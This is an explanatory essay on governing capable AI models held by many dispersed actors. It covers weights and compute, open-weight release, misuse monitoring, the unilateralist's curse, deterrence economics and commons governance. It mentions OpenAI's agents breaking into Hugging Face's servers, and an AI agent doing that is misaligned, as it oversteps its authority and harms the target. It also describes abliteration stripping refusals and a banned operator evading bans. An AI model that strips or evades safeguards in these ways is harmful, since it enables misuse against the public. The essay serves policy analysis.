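# Governing AI Capabilities Held by Many Dispersed Private and Local Actors

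## What changes when many hold capable AI

Most AI rules and company safety practices developed around frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. Those rules rely on the developer to monitor its users, refuse some requests and cut people off. But a growing number of people, firms, groups and public bodies, here called holders, can run capable systems without the developer's permission or supervision. With thousands of holders, it is unclear how much anyone can still prevent, notice or agree on.

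### Weights, chips and files

A model of this sort is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with whatever the user types. Training sets the weights. A computer works through an enormous body of text, predicts what comes next at each point, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Inference is using the trained model to answer a request. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training that changes an existing model's behaviour, such as its legal vocabulary or its readiness to discuss explosives, at a small fraction of the original cost. Compute means the hardware and arithmetic that these processes use. Researchers measure training compute by counting individual arithmetic operations, called FLOP.

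Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone may download, run and alter. An open-weight model isn't necessarily open-source in the full sense, since the developer can keep the training data and methods private. A developer can also sell access to a model and publish its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI began selling access to its Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and released the weights on July 27, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide from the chip-rental firm Vast.ai. The newsletter article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* placed it just behind the best closed models on many benchmarks. Moonshot AI's documentation, also titled *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at any one step.

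Running such a model takes far less hardware than training it. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI, while running one takes a single cluster of a few GPUs. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the ability to restrain AI, but this difference in hardware does not depend on that view.

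By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight for every token of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and inference takes about two. Training a model with 104 billion active weights, the number in Kimi K3, on 30 trillion tokens, a round figure for illustration only, would take 6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion, or roughly 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. A question and answer totaling 2,000 tokens would take 2 × 104 billion × 2,000, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁴. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish the arithmetic for the question and answer in about a second, but would need nearly 1,500 years for the training. With 10,000 such chips, the training would take a little under two months.

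For a private holder the harder limit is memory, because the whole model file has to sit where the chips can reach it quickly. One user on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, estimated that Kimi K3 needs about 1.56 terabytes. Another reckoned that the best arrangement for a small organisation is a cluster of 16 desktop units at a little over $100,000. Both are enthusiasts' estimates, and the exact cost is unreliable. Slightly older models can run on less hardware. Alpha Insights' *Kimi K2.5* relays a January 2026 post by Alex Cheema, who reported running that one-trillion-weight model on two desktop Macs at 24 tokens a second, faster than most people read.

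Nobody can recall a published model file, because each download is a complete copy that works without the original. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, gives the example of GPT4chan, a model trained on racist hate speech, which users downloaded nearly 1,500 times before it was taken down. Its removal did not affect those copies. Similarly, a developer can publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make anyone install it. Barnett extends the point to unpublished models. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves more along the way, so a developer who deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove it.

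### One request, sent twice

Suppose someone asks an online AI service to write a program that will break into a hospital's patient records. The request comes through an account and runs on machines that the company controls. Classifiers, programs trained to spot prohibited content, check the request, and they check the answer before or after delivery. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes this arrangement for the company's closed-weight Claude models. The model may also refuse because of its training. The company has a record of the exchange unless it has agreed not to retain that customer's data. Its staff can search such records for patterns, connect one account to others, and close them.

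One real case went through most of these steps. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for hazardous virus research. The application pointed to a military institute, so investigators looked further and found a platform that resold access to dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks and informed the authorities. The operator was back within days, and later set up the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. The measures did not keep the operator out, but they forced it to use new identities, and its return gave Anthropic a second look at what the platform was doing.

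Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. Anthropic had counted 1.45 million for the preceding six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the later period and won 42,000. The totals include bans for any reason, including use from an unsupported country, so they measure how often the company can act but are weak evidence of how many people meant harm.

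When the same request goes to a model on a private machine, it stays on that machine. The holder has no account with a provider and decides whether to keep a log. No classifier screens the request unless the holder installs one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which documents two open-weight models, warns that some firms will have to add safeguards to match those of OpenAI's own service. The card also acknowledges that OpenAI cannot add protections or revoke access after release.

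Once others hold a model's weights, the only safeguard that remains is the refusal behavior the developer trained into them, and holders can weaken it. They can do this by fine-tuning or by "abliteration", a technique that strips out a model's tendency to refuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) criticizes release tests that measure only how often the published version refuses, because a determined attacker will use a modified version.

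The missing filter sometimes helps defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, safeguards on closed models misclassified Hugging Face's attempts at reverse engineering as an attack and blocked them. The company turned to open-weight models for help with the investigation, CBS News reports.

### Five kinds of holder

The simplest case is a person who has downloaded a model. OpenAI's instructions for gpt-oss amount to downloading the file and running it with one of several common programs, and they also cover fine-tuning. The person can then do anything the model is capable of, as fast as the available hardware allows. The download site may record the address that fetched the file, but after that there may be no outside observer. If the person rents the hardware, the supplier knows at least that someone is renting it.

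A small firm that fine-tunes a model and resells it reaches many more people, most of whom will never know which model the product is built on. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in a joint paper covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance. A customer who tests only whether the product works would not notice. The companies advise buyers to check a cryptographic signature first, to confirm that the file is the one its developer published. The firm is easy to find, since it has a name, a bank account and customers who can complain or sue. It can also see what its customers ask the model, which perhaps nobody else can.

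Hosting services run published models on their own servers and charge for answers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can do this, and names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among those that do. Like the developer in the first version of the example, a host can log, filter and refuse requests, and close accounts. The host or its government decides whether it does. The think tank welcomes competition among hosts because it pushes prices towards the cost of computing, but competition also lets a customer refused by one host turn to another.

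The owner of a small chip cluster can run large models without a host, fine-tune them, and rent capacity to strangers. Chip sellers know who the first buyer was, and the electricity supplier knows how much power the cluster uses. Neither learns what the chips compute, and a resale can leave no record of the new owner. Barnett proposes that governments limit direct chip sales to small buyers and steer them towards remote access, which keeps the hardware in a few large data centres. Governments would still have sites to monitor, but small users would again depend on large operators.

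Local public bodies, such as a police force or a hospital, have a legitimate reason to hold a model themselves, since their records are confidential. OpenAI's launch announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI releases gpt-oss*, offered the models to governments among others and described early partners keeping them on their own premises for data security. A public body can run its model on records that no private holder has, and use the results with official authority. Where independent courts, auditors and elected councils exist, they can in principle inspect it. There is little evidence about local bodies running their own models, and the nearest case involves a model hosted by its developer. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* mentions a Chinese municipal bureau that profiled overseas activists and used Claude for surveillance. Anthropic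 knew because the bureau was a customer. With a downloaded model, the bureau could have done comparable work without any foreign company noticing.

### The SHADOW routes

Kembery's dissertation, finished at Cambridge in July 2024, groups the ways capability spreads beyond the large developers under the acronym SHADOW: small, hidden, augmented, decentralised and open-weight. He challenges what he calls the "Big Compute" assumption, that dangerous models will always need huge, expensive and therefore visible installations.

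Small models can now do with little compute what once took a lot. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language ability halves about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13. Over five years, it would fall by a factor of about 140 at the central rate, and by roughly 25 to 2,500 across the range. Two years later, Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 per year. These estimates vary so widely that the downward trend is much more certain than the date when any given capability will require little compute.

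*Hidden models* are those that escape official notice, which Kembery says can happen in three ways. A model may fall below a compute threshold, the amount of training compute at which a legal duty begins; it may exceed the threshold but go unreported; or it may be in another jurisdiction with different rules. Kembery admits that hidden models are not strictly a technological route, and they are better read as a condition that the other routes make more common.

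*Augmented models* gain abilities after training, through better prompting, added tools, fine-tuning or merging with other models. Kembery cites work that found gains equal to 5 to 20 times more training compute, for less than 1% of the cost. A regulator may therefore have to reassess a model it judged harmless at release. Kembery suggests replacing the image of a "frontier" with that of a high-water mark, with every older model below it still relevant.

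*Decentralised processes* spread the work over many owners' machines, either by renting scattered chips through an online marketplace or by training one model across several sites. Kembery acknowledges that this was marginal in 2024, when the marketplace Akash offered 85 chips of one type and a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400 of the same type. He worried about enforcement, because one design he discusses would have required action against 256 separate parties to stop a single model.

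*Open-weight models* are the route already described, and the other routes can build on them. A holder can shrink a published model, augment it, and run it on rented chips in another country.

Barnett's list of ways governments could lose control overlaps with Kembery's, and he also rates how hard each would be to undo. He rates algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse, and distributed training and losing track of chips "difficult". The ratings are one author's judgment, but the pattern makes sense because knowledge and files are very easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that someone might find.

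### Control, monitoring and agreed limits

People who ask whether dispersed AI is governable tend to run together three tasks that can succeed or fail separately.

Control means preventing an act, as an online AI service does when its filter blocks an answer. Once a model's weights are published, control has to come from elsewhere, usually from a control point, which is a place in the supply chain where a few parties supply something that many holders need, such as chips, cloud services, hosting or payments. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control at publication but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A supplier that refuses to sell chips to a buyer makes the buyer's plans harder to carry out, even without knowing what they are.

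Monitoring means knowing of an act, either in time to intervene or afterwards. It can succeed where control fails, as when Anthropic watched its banned operator return. It is probably the task that suffers most when users leave online services, because so much of what is now known about misuse comes from running those services. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports the company's claim that providers have a view of threats "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack." Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but one of its own cases indirectly supports the claim. A military researcher it caught was also running a private model on an internal network, and Anthropic learned of that model only because the researcher had connected it to software built with Claude.

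Holders of capable AI keep to agreed limits because others do. Barnett argues that states will accept prolonged restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are doing the same, and points to the START nuclear treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspection despite deep distrust. Thousands of small holders have no such inspectors. A firm that keeps the safety filter on its product may lose customers to a competitor that removes its own, and it cannot inspect the competitor's servers to check.

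How much it matters if some holders break a rule depends on the harm involved. An industry rule against fake customer reviews does most of its good even if one firm in ten cheats, and the honest firms still have reason to follow it. But a single holder who breaks a limit on AI help with making pathogens could do most of the damage the limit was meant to prevent.

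## Models of control over many independent actors

When one breach can do most of the damage, the risk depends mainly on whether anyone breaks the limit. Suppose n people each have a probability p of breaking it over some period, independently of one another. All n keep it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one breaks it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the probability of at least one breach is 4.9% for five people and 99.3% for 500. Bringing it down to 4.9% for 500 people would require cutting p to about 0.01%.

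### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) derives this formula for a case in which nobody means any harm. Several actors can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous scientific result. Each wants to act only if the step would do good overall, and each estimates its value with some random error. If the true value is negative, the step still happens if the most optimistic actor overestimates it enough to think it positive. The proposed name comes from the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

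In their model, an actor thinks the step worthwhile with probability p = 1 − F(−V), where V is the step's true value and F is the cumulative distribution of the actors' errors in estimating it. If the errors are normally distributed and V is one standard deviation below zero, about 16% of actors will think the step worthwhile, and four actors are enough for a roughly even chance that at least one goes ahead. If V is three standard deviations below zero, only about one actor in 740 will think the step worthwhile. The chance that someone takes it is then under 1% with five actors, but 49% with 500.

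One historical case of a single actor deciding for many is Thomas Austin, the grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so and had not. The publication of the hydrogen bomb's mechanism is a closer parallel to the publication of model weights. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism when, in the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive* magazine pieced it together and printed it, believing that nuclear secrecy fuelled the Cold War. When several developers are able to publish a model with some dangerous capability, the most optimistic of them similarly decides for all the rest, and nobody can reverse the decision.

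Well-meaning actors can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one worked example, the best threshold for action is an estimated value 0.54 standard deviations above zero with two actors and 1 standard deviation above zero with four. They can also hold a vote or defer to existing law. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that deferring to national law recreates the problem among countries, since the most optimistic country will be the most likely to allow the step.

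A post titled *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* objects that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw of collective action in general, when actors who know their own fallibility can hold back enough to avoid most of it. Bostrom and colleagues grant something close to this, though they doubt that real people can do the calculation. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* appeals to history instead, and can cite the 2016 paper's own concession that mavericks and whistleblowers often turned out to be right. (The paper replies that people may simply remember the successes better.)

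Neither objection helps much with deliberate misuse. Someone who wants to cause harm hasn't misjudged the value of the act and won't raise their threshold for acting. The formula still applies to such people, with p now measuring malice or recklessness, but remedies that rely on goodwill don't work on them.

### Covert projects and the problem of independence

The same arithmetic applies when any one member of a group can spoil an undertaking. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where one permanent member can veto a resolution that all the others support. Similarly, any participant in a covert AI project may report it. If each of m participants reports with probability q, the authorities hear of the project with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. At q = 1%, that is about 3% for three participants, 40% for 50 and 95% for 300. Most officials who could have leaked the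 Pentagon Papers presumably thought it wrong to do so, but it took only one, Daniel Ellsberg, to leak them. Schemes that protect or reward whistleblowers work by raising q.

This advantage depends on how many people a project needs. If AI lets three people do what used to take 300, the chance of a report falls from 95% to 3%, while the number of groups able to try probably rises. Dispersed capability could then make enforcement harder under both versions of the formula.

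Both versions also assume that holders act independently, which is doubtful because they read the same forums, download the same altered models and react to the same events. If no holder is tempted to break a limit in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth every holder is tempted and has a 10% chance of yielding, the average p is still 1% a year. But the chance that at least one of 500 holders breaks the limit in a given year is then about 10%, rather than 99.3%, and the bad year brings about 50 breaches at once. Correlation therefore makes years with a breach less common, which helps prevent a first disaster, but it concentrates the breaches, which makes responding to them harder.

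Correlation among a covert project's members makes it less likely that an enforcer will receive a report. The project can choose members for loyalty or make sure they all fear the same boss. It can also divide the work so that few of them understand what they would be reporting. If all 300 members have the same reason to keep quiet, the chance that at least one reports may be little higher than if there were only one potential informant. Even a member who loses faith in the project may leave without reporting it, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did when he left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

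The chance of a breach also depends on how holders differ. A hundred holders who each have a 1% chance of breaking a limit produce at least one breach 63% of the time. If 99 of them never would and one certainly will, the average risk is still 1% but a breach is certain. Preventing it then depends on finding that one person, and a campaign to improve everyone's habits would achieve little.

### Deterrence and the judgment-proof firm

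Threats of punishment are meant to lower p. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) treats an offender like anyone else deciding how to spend time and money, someone who commits the offence if its expected utility is higher than that of the alternatives. For someone indifferent to risk, the strength of the threat is the probability of detection and conviction times the penalty. Police and courts cost money, while a fine mostly transfers it, so Becker concluded that a state facing such offenders could save money by catching very few of them and fining those few enormously.

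Raising a fine stops adding deterrence once the fine exceeds what the offender owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observes that a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Now take a small AI reseller with assets of $200,000 and a 10% chance that the authorities detect a breach and make it pay. Its expected sanction is at most $20,000, whether the harm is $50,000 or $50 million. If it would earn $30,000 by removing the safety filter from its product, it can expect to profit from the breach. Raising the maximum fine from $1 million to $100 million does not change this, but raising the chance of detection to 20% increases the expected sanction to $40,000, which is more than the firm would gain.

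Because a firm can't pay more than its assets, it also has less reason to be careful. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L the loss if it happens. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L, but a risk-neutral firm with assets y, smaller than L, minimises x + p(x)y. Suppose $15,000 of testing would cut the chance of a $5 million accident from 2% to 1%. The testing would prevent $50,000 of expected harm, but a firm with $200,000 in assets would skip it, because it would save the firm only $2,000 in expected liability even if courts always found the culprit.

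Shavell shows that the legal rule can affect whether a firm tests. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. A firm worth $1 million would skip the testing under strict liability, because testing would lower its expected payment by only $10,000. It would test under negligence, because testing would eliminate an expected payment of $20,000. The $200,000 firm would skip the testing under either rule. This analysis assumes that a court can determine how much testing a firm should do on a model it downloaded and altered.

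In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the judgment-proof defendant, who cannot pay, from the "disappearing" defendant, who never comes to court. An anonymous holder of a downloaded model could easily be both.

The usual objection to the deterrence formula is that people don't respond to its two terms in the way it predicts. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly think certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and estimates for seven American felonies tended to support this. In his theory, this would mean that offenders like risk. *Mueller-Smith's work contradicts Becker's theory* (University of Michigan Population Studies Center, 2015) reports Michael Mueller-Smith's finding that long prison sentences often turned prisoners into career criminals, so severe punishment could increase crime. A person who wants to release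 a pathogen is also probably not comparing sums of money.

### Ways around empty pockets

Under a bond, a firm or its backer deposits money in advance, say $1 million, and forfeits it if the firm commits a breach. Governments once required similar bonds of privateers, the private warships they licensed. If the chance of detection is 10%, the deposit adds $100,000 to the expected sanction. Shavell discusses a similar rule, which allows only firms with some minimum of assets to operate, and his objection to it also applies to bonds. A chemical plant might cause expected losses of $100,000 a year but be capable of causing several million in a bad accident. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could have paid for the expected losses and might have run the plant carefully. An AI rule of this kind would mainly restrict small firms and have almost no effect on frontier developers.

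Compulsory insurance lets a firm pay for the harm it is expected to cause without owning enough to cover the worst case. Few poor firms would buy it voluntarily, because a firm with $30,000 that insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. If insurance is required by law, a firm that can't afford the premium stays out of the business, which is often the right outcome.

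In Shavell's model, an insured firm takes the efficient level of care if its insurer can check its precautions and price them into the premium. If the insurer can't, a fully insured firm takes no care and is more dangerous than an uninsured firm that fears losing its assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, keeps this distinction and adds that either requirement may undesirably exclude people with few assets. An insurer could test the filter on a hosted AI service fairly cheaply, but would find it much harder to test one on a model running on a customer's own machine.

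Licensing requires a firm to meet safety rules before it may operate, so safety depends less on how much money the firm has. But the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and a licensed firm pays nothing for any harm it still causes after complying. More firms may therefore enter the business than if they had to pay for that harm.

Lawmakers can also make a richer party liable for the harm someone else causes, as they do when they hold an employer liable for an employee's actions. Shavell expects this to reduce risk to the degree that the richer party has assets at stake and can control the injurer's actions. A hosting service can have enough assets, and it can monitor its customers and cut them off. The developer of a published model may have ample assets but loses control once someone downloads the model, so liability can influence its decision to publish but little afterwards.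 A chip seller controls the first sale. Prison is the remaining option for people with nothing to lose financially, but it is expensive and the state has to find them first.

### When the least careful member decides

Holders are possible sources of harm, but they also contribute to a common protection, and the damage one careless member does depends on how the contributions combine. Economists traditionally added them up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only the smallest contribution, min(x₁, …, xₙ), and under the best-shot rule it gets the largest, max(x₁, …, xₙ). The weakest-link rule applies when every household on a low island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, because the water comes in at the lowest stretch. The search for a fix to a software flaw is closer to best-shot, because one team's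 success can serve everybody.

Theory gives some reason for optimism about weakest-link protection, even with thousands of members. A household that neglects its stretch of an island's sea defences lowers the protection of every house, including its own, so it can't free-ride on its neighbours. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this prediction with sequential contributions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. They found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule.

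This result is hard to apply to AI because it assumes that everyone on the island wants to stay dry. A hosting service that sells unfiltered answers profits from having weaker safeguards than others, while the damage falls mostly on other people. The weakest safeguards still determine how well the group is protected, but the service lacks the islanders' incentive to strengthen its own.

Protection also depends on how hard the attacker looks. If 95 of 100 hosting services refuse a dangerous request and five answer it, a casual user who tries one at random is refused 95% of the time, so protection is close to the average and each additional careful host improves it. A persistent user who tries 20 different hosts has a 68% chance of finding one that answers, and a user who can look up a list of permissive hosts will always succeed. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) covers intermediate "weaker-link"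 goods, for which the smallest contribution counts most but the others still count, and shows that self-enforcing arrangements can leave members better off. That gives hosts some reason to agree on common filters even when a few will stay outside, provided that the threat comes largely from people who give up easily.

Much defensive work does not fit the weakest-link model. A hospital that secures its own servers gets most of the benefit whatever the clinic across town does, unless their networks are connected. Developing a patch may take only one good team, but each holder has to install it separately.

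### Ostrom's conditions for keeping a limit

Some groups keep limits on a shared resource without an outside authority forcing every member to comply. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying them. Her *Beyond Markets and States* (2009) reports that merely letting participants talk reduced overharvesting, contrary to the predictions of game theory. It also reports that studies of Nepalese irrigation systems and of forests around the world challenge the presumption that governments always manage resources better than users. Trust was central to her explanation. Mongabay's *Can Elinor Ostrom’s revolutionary ideas halt climate change* (2014) recalls her remark that people without trust won't cooperate unless they are immediately facing a gun.

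Elinor Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* proposed eight design principles, based on features common to lasting arrangements. They include clear membership, monitoring, sanctions that start small and grow with repeated offences, and local institutions nested inside larger ones. A member's choice can be written in terms of deterrence, though Ostrom's principles are not themselves a formula. A member keeps to the limit if g < ms + c, where g is the gain from breaking it, m the chance that others notice, s the sanction they impose, and c the member's own loss if cooperation breaks down. An irrigator's neighbours can see the water level and will still be there next year to impose sanctions, and an irrigator who takes too much also suffers if the canal runs dry.

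Anonymous holders of copyable software meet almost none of these conditions. Their membership has no boundary, since any holder can create another by copying a file, and a download count doesn't identify people. The table *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* describes monitors who "actively audit biophysical conditions and user behavior", but neighbours have nothing to audit when a model runs on a private machine.

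Graduated sanctions require that repeat offenders can be identified. The operator whom Anthropic banned in 2026 returned within days under new identities, even though the service used accounts. The harshest sanction in a commons is exclusion from the resource, which is impossible when someone already has the model file. Nested institutions could link a local association of hosts to a national regulator and perhaps to an international agreement, but an anonymous holder wouldn't belong even to the local association.

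The largest mismatch is in c. Copying a model doesn't leave less of it for others, so a holder who misuses it doesn't deplete anything the other holders need. Most of the harm falls on people who don't hold the model. Holders may share another kind of resource, such as public tolerance of open models, but each person's share in it is tiny.

Ostrom's conditions fit some holders much better than others. Hospitals in one region, or police forces under one ministry, are few and permanent, and auditors can visit them. Commercial hosts can also be counted, and they have reputations to protect. Self-imposed limits with mutual inspection look at least plausible for these groups, but anonymous holders are a separate problem.

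### When private reward exceeds social sanction

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) examine the related hope that firms, nonprofits and professional bodies will govern the technology themselves. They call this subnational governance and take its record seriously. In 1940 the physicist Leó Szilard persuaded Louis Turner not to publish the idea for a plutonium bomb. In 1975, after a temporary moratorium on research into recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, biologists at the Asilomar conference in California agreed on safety measures for the work. Those measures shaped later standards in the field.

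Asilomar worked through professional rewards and punishments. It could not restrain experts who were rewarded elsewhere or were outside the profession's social circles, and it did not prevent the later birth of gene-edited babies. Emery‑Xu and colleagues conclude that self-government needs a consensus on what to prevent, plus a social sanction that profit or security does not outweigh. In the terms used above, self-government fails when g is larger than ms + c. They judge this failure likely for some uses of advanced AI, and note that a 2017 attempt to repeat Asilomar for AI produced principles but no concrete measures to contain risk.

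Emery‑Xu and colleagues' argument mainly concerns races between states and large firms, where the reward can be enormous. A small reseller stands to gain far less, but the sanction is also weaker, because someone unknown to a profession has no standing in it to lose. They also describe how Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, used AI to find 40,000 potential toxins within hours, almost as an afterthought. Its researchers had reason to care about their profession's opinion, but someone repeating the search alone might not.

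Emery‑Xu and colleagues acknowledge that social networks may make professional disapproval more effective than it used to be. They also distinguish races from coordination problems, in which everyone would follow a common standard if they could agree on one. A shared format for reporting flaws in models might spread even if no one were penalized for ignoring it. But a rule that makes those who follow it lose customers would probably need enforcement, which they want states or international bodies to provide.

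### Missing numbers

Some of these results need no data about AI. Raising a fine above the offender's assets adds no financial deterrence, whatever the detection rate, and adding an independent actor who might break a limit can only raise the chance that someone does. A model can also be used to calculate a break-even point, such as the 15% detection rate above which the reseller tempted by $30,000 no longer gains from the breach. Data are needed to determine whether the real detection rate is nearer 1% or 50%, how many capable holders there are as capability spreads, and how correlated they are.

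Even a clean record may be weak evidence about p, the chance that any one holder commits a breach in a given year. If an authority watches 500 independent holders for a year and would notice any breach, a year without one implies with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.6%. If the authority notices only one breach in ten, that upper bound rises to about 6%, and some 30 breaches could have occurred unnoticed.

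## The dispute over restricting the spread or preparing for it

As AI gets cheaper, more people gain access to dangerous capabilities. Governments can try to slow this spread (non-proliferation). They can also use the time before a capability spreads to reduce the harm it will do once many people have it (adaptation). Most writers on the subject want some of each, but they disagree about how long restriction can work, what its drawbacks would be, and whether some capabilities are too dangerous to let spread at all.

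### Two effects of cheaper training

Training a program to classify the photographs in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to cheaper chips and to better algorithms, which need fewer operations for the same result. They write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time.

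As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of AI performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect, and this benefits the biggest spenders too. In their example, a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget, and a capability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. The developer reaches that level first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the developer is well past it and may have found further capabilities that nobody else has.

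The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread to many holders. During this period, a few identifiable companies know what everyone else will soon be able to do.

A leading developer's advantage matters only while better performance is useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has barely improved them since, so smaller developers could catch up. In direct competition, however, even a tiny advantage can matter a lot. A trading firm whose model is only slightly faster than its rivals' may take most of the profit.

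Publishing a model's weights bypasses this sequence, because people who could never have paid for the training can get the model on the day of release. Some dangerous abilities may also not need a large training budget. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of the number used for GPT-3, a language model from the same period. Similar tools might help someone design a pathogen, so watching only the largest developers could miss them.

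### Will the leaders stay ahead?

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) expect the advantage of leading developers to shrink even if those developers outspend everyone else by a huge and growing margin. They start from a formula fitted to earlier language models, loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, where C is training compute and loss measures how badly a model predicts text. More compute moves the loss towards 1.7 but never below it, and each tenfold increase removes only about 30% of the remaining gap.

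In the model, a "meek" developer has a fixed training budget of $1,000. A leader starts with the same budget and raises it about 3.6-fold every year. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and algorithmic progress multiplies their effective compute by another 2.8. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. If $1,000 initially buys 10²⁰ operations, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, when the leader is spending about $340 million, and to 0.01 after twenty.

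By then the leader would have to spend more than $100 trillion, about what the world economy produces in a year, so the assumed growth in its spending must stop sooner. Slower growth in the leader's spending would close the gap faster.

But small developers can fall further behind in time even as the gap in loss shrinks. On the same assumptions, the meek developer matches the leader's year-5 model in year 9.7 and its year-10 model in year 19.3, so the lag grows from 4.7 years to 9.3. If a capability becomes dangerous at some fixed level, the lag matters more than the gap in loss, and these assumptions imply a long lag for anyone who has to train from scratch.

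Most holders don't train models from scratch. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for a fixed budget, the size of model a user can afford to run grows about ninefold a year. A tenfold larger model corresponds to about 100 times as much training compute, so users catch up far faster than trainers, provided they are given access to the models. Prices on a public leaderboard are consistent with this. The best models at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best at any price. A comparison by model size, a rough proxy for the training budget, was inconclusive, and the gap may even have been widening.

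They also acknowledge that the argument assumes every model learns to predict the same body of human text, so that the leaders eventually run out of things to learn. But reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, can teach skills that the text does not contain, and developers now use it heavily. The argument also fails in competition, where a slightly better hacker may beat a slightly worse defender nearly every time.

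Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability between models. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task in 36% of attempts, while one at 90% completes it in 12%. Gundlach and colleagues find that the leaders' advantage lasts longer when a task needs several correct steps in a row. An attack on a power grid is presumably such a task.

### The case for restriction

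In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Keeping the method secret would fail because other physicists would discover it too. A government could ban glass and seize batteries, but people would hide some. Sooner or later, nihilists, extortionists and curious people would start destroying cities. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and Bostrom thinks we were lucky that it does.

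Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing illegal acts, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them. He defines devastation as at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but does not claim that it is true.

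Deterrence does little against the last group. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would be more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. Halving their number would help surprisingly little, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. If the number required could lie anywhere across five orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely, halving the number of available attackers would reduce it by only 0.3 of an order, or 6% of the range. Bostrom estimates that this would cut the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%.

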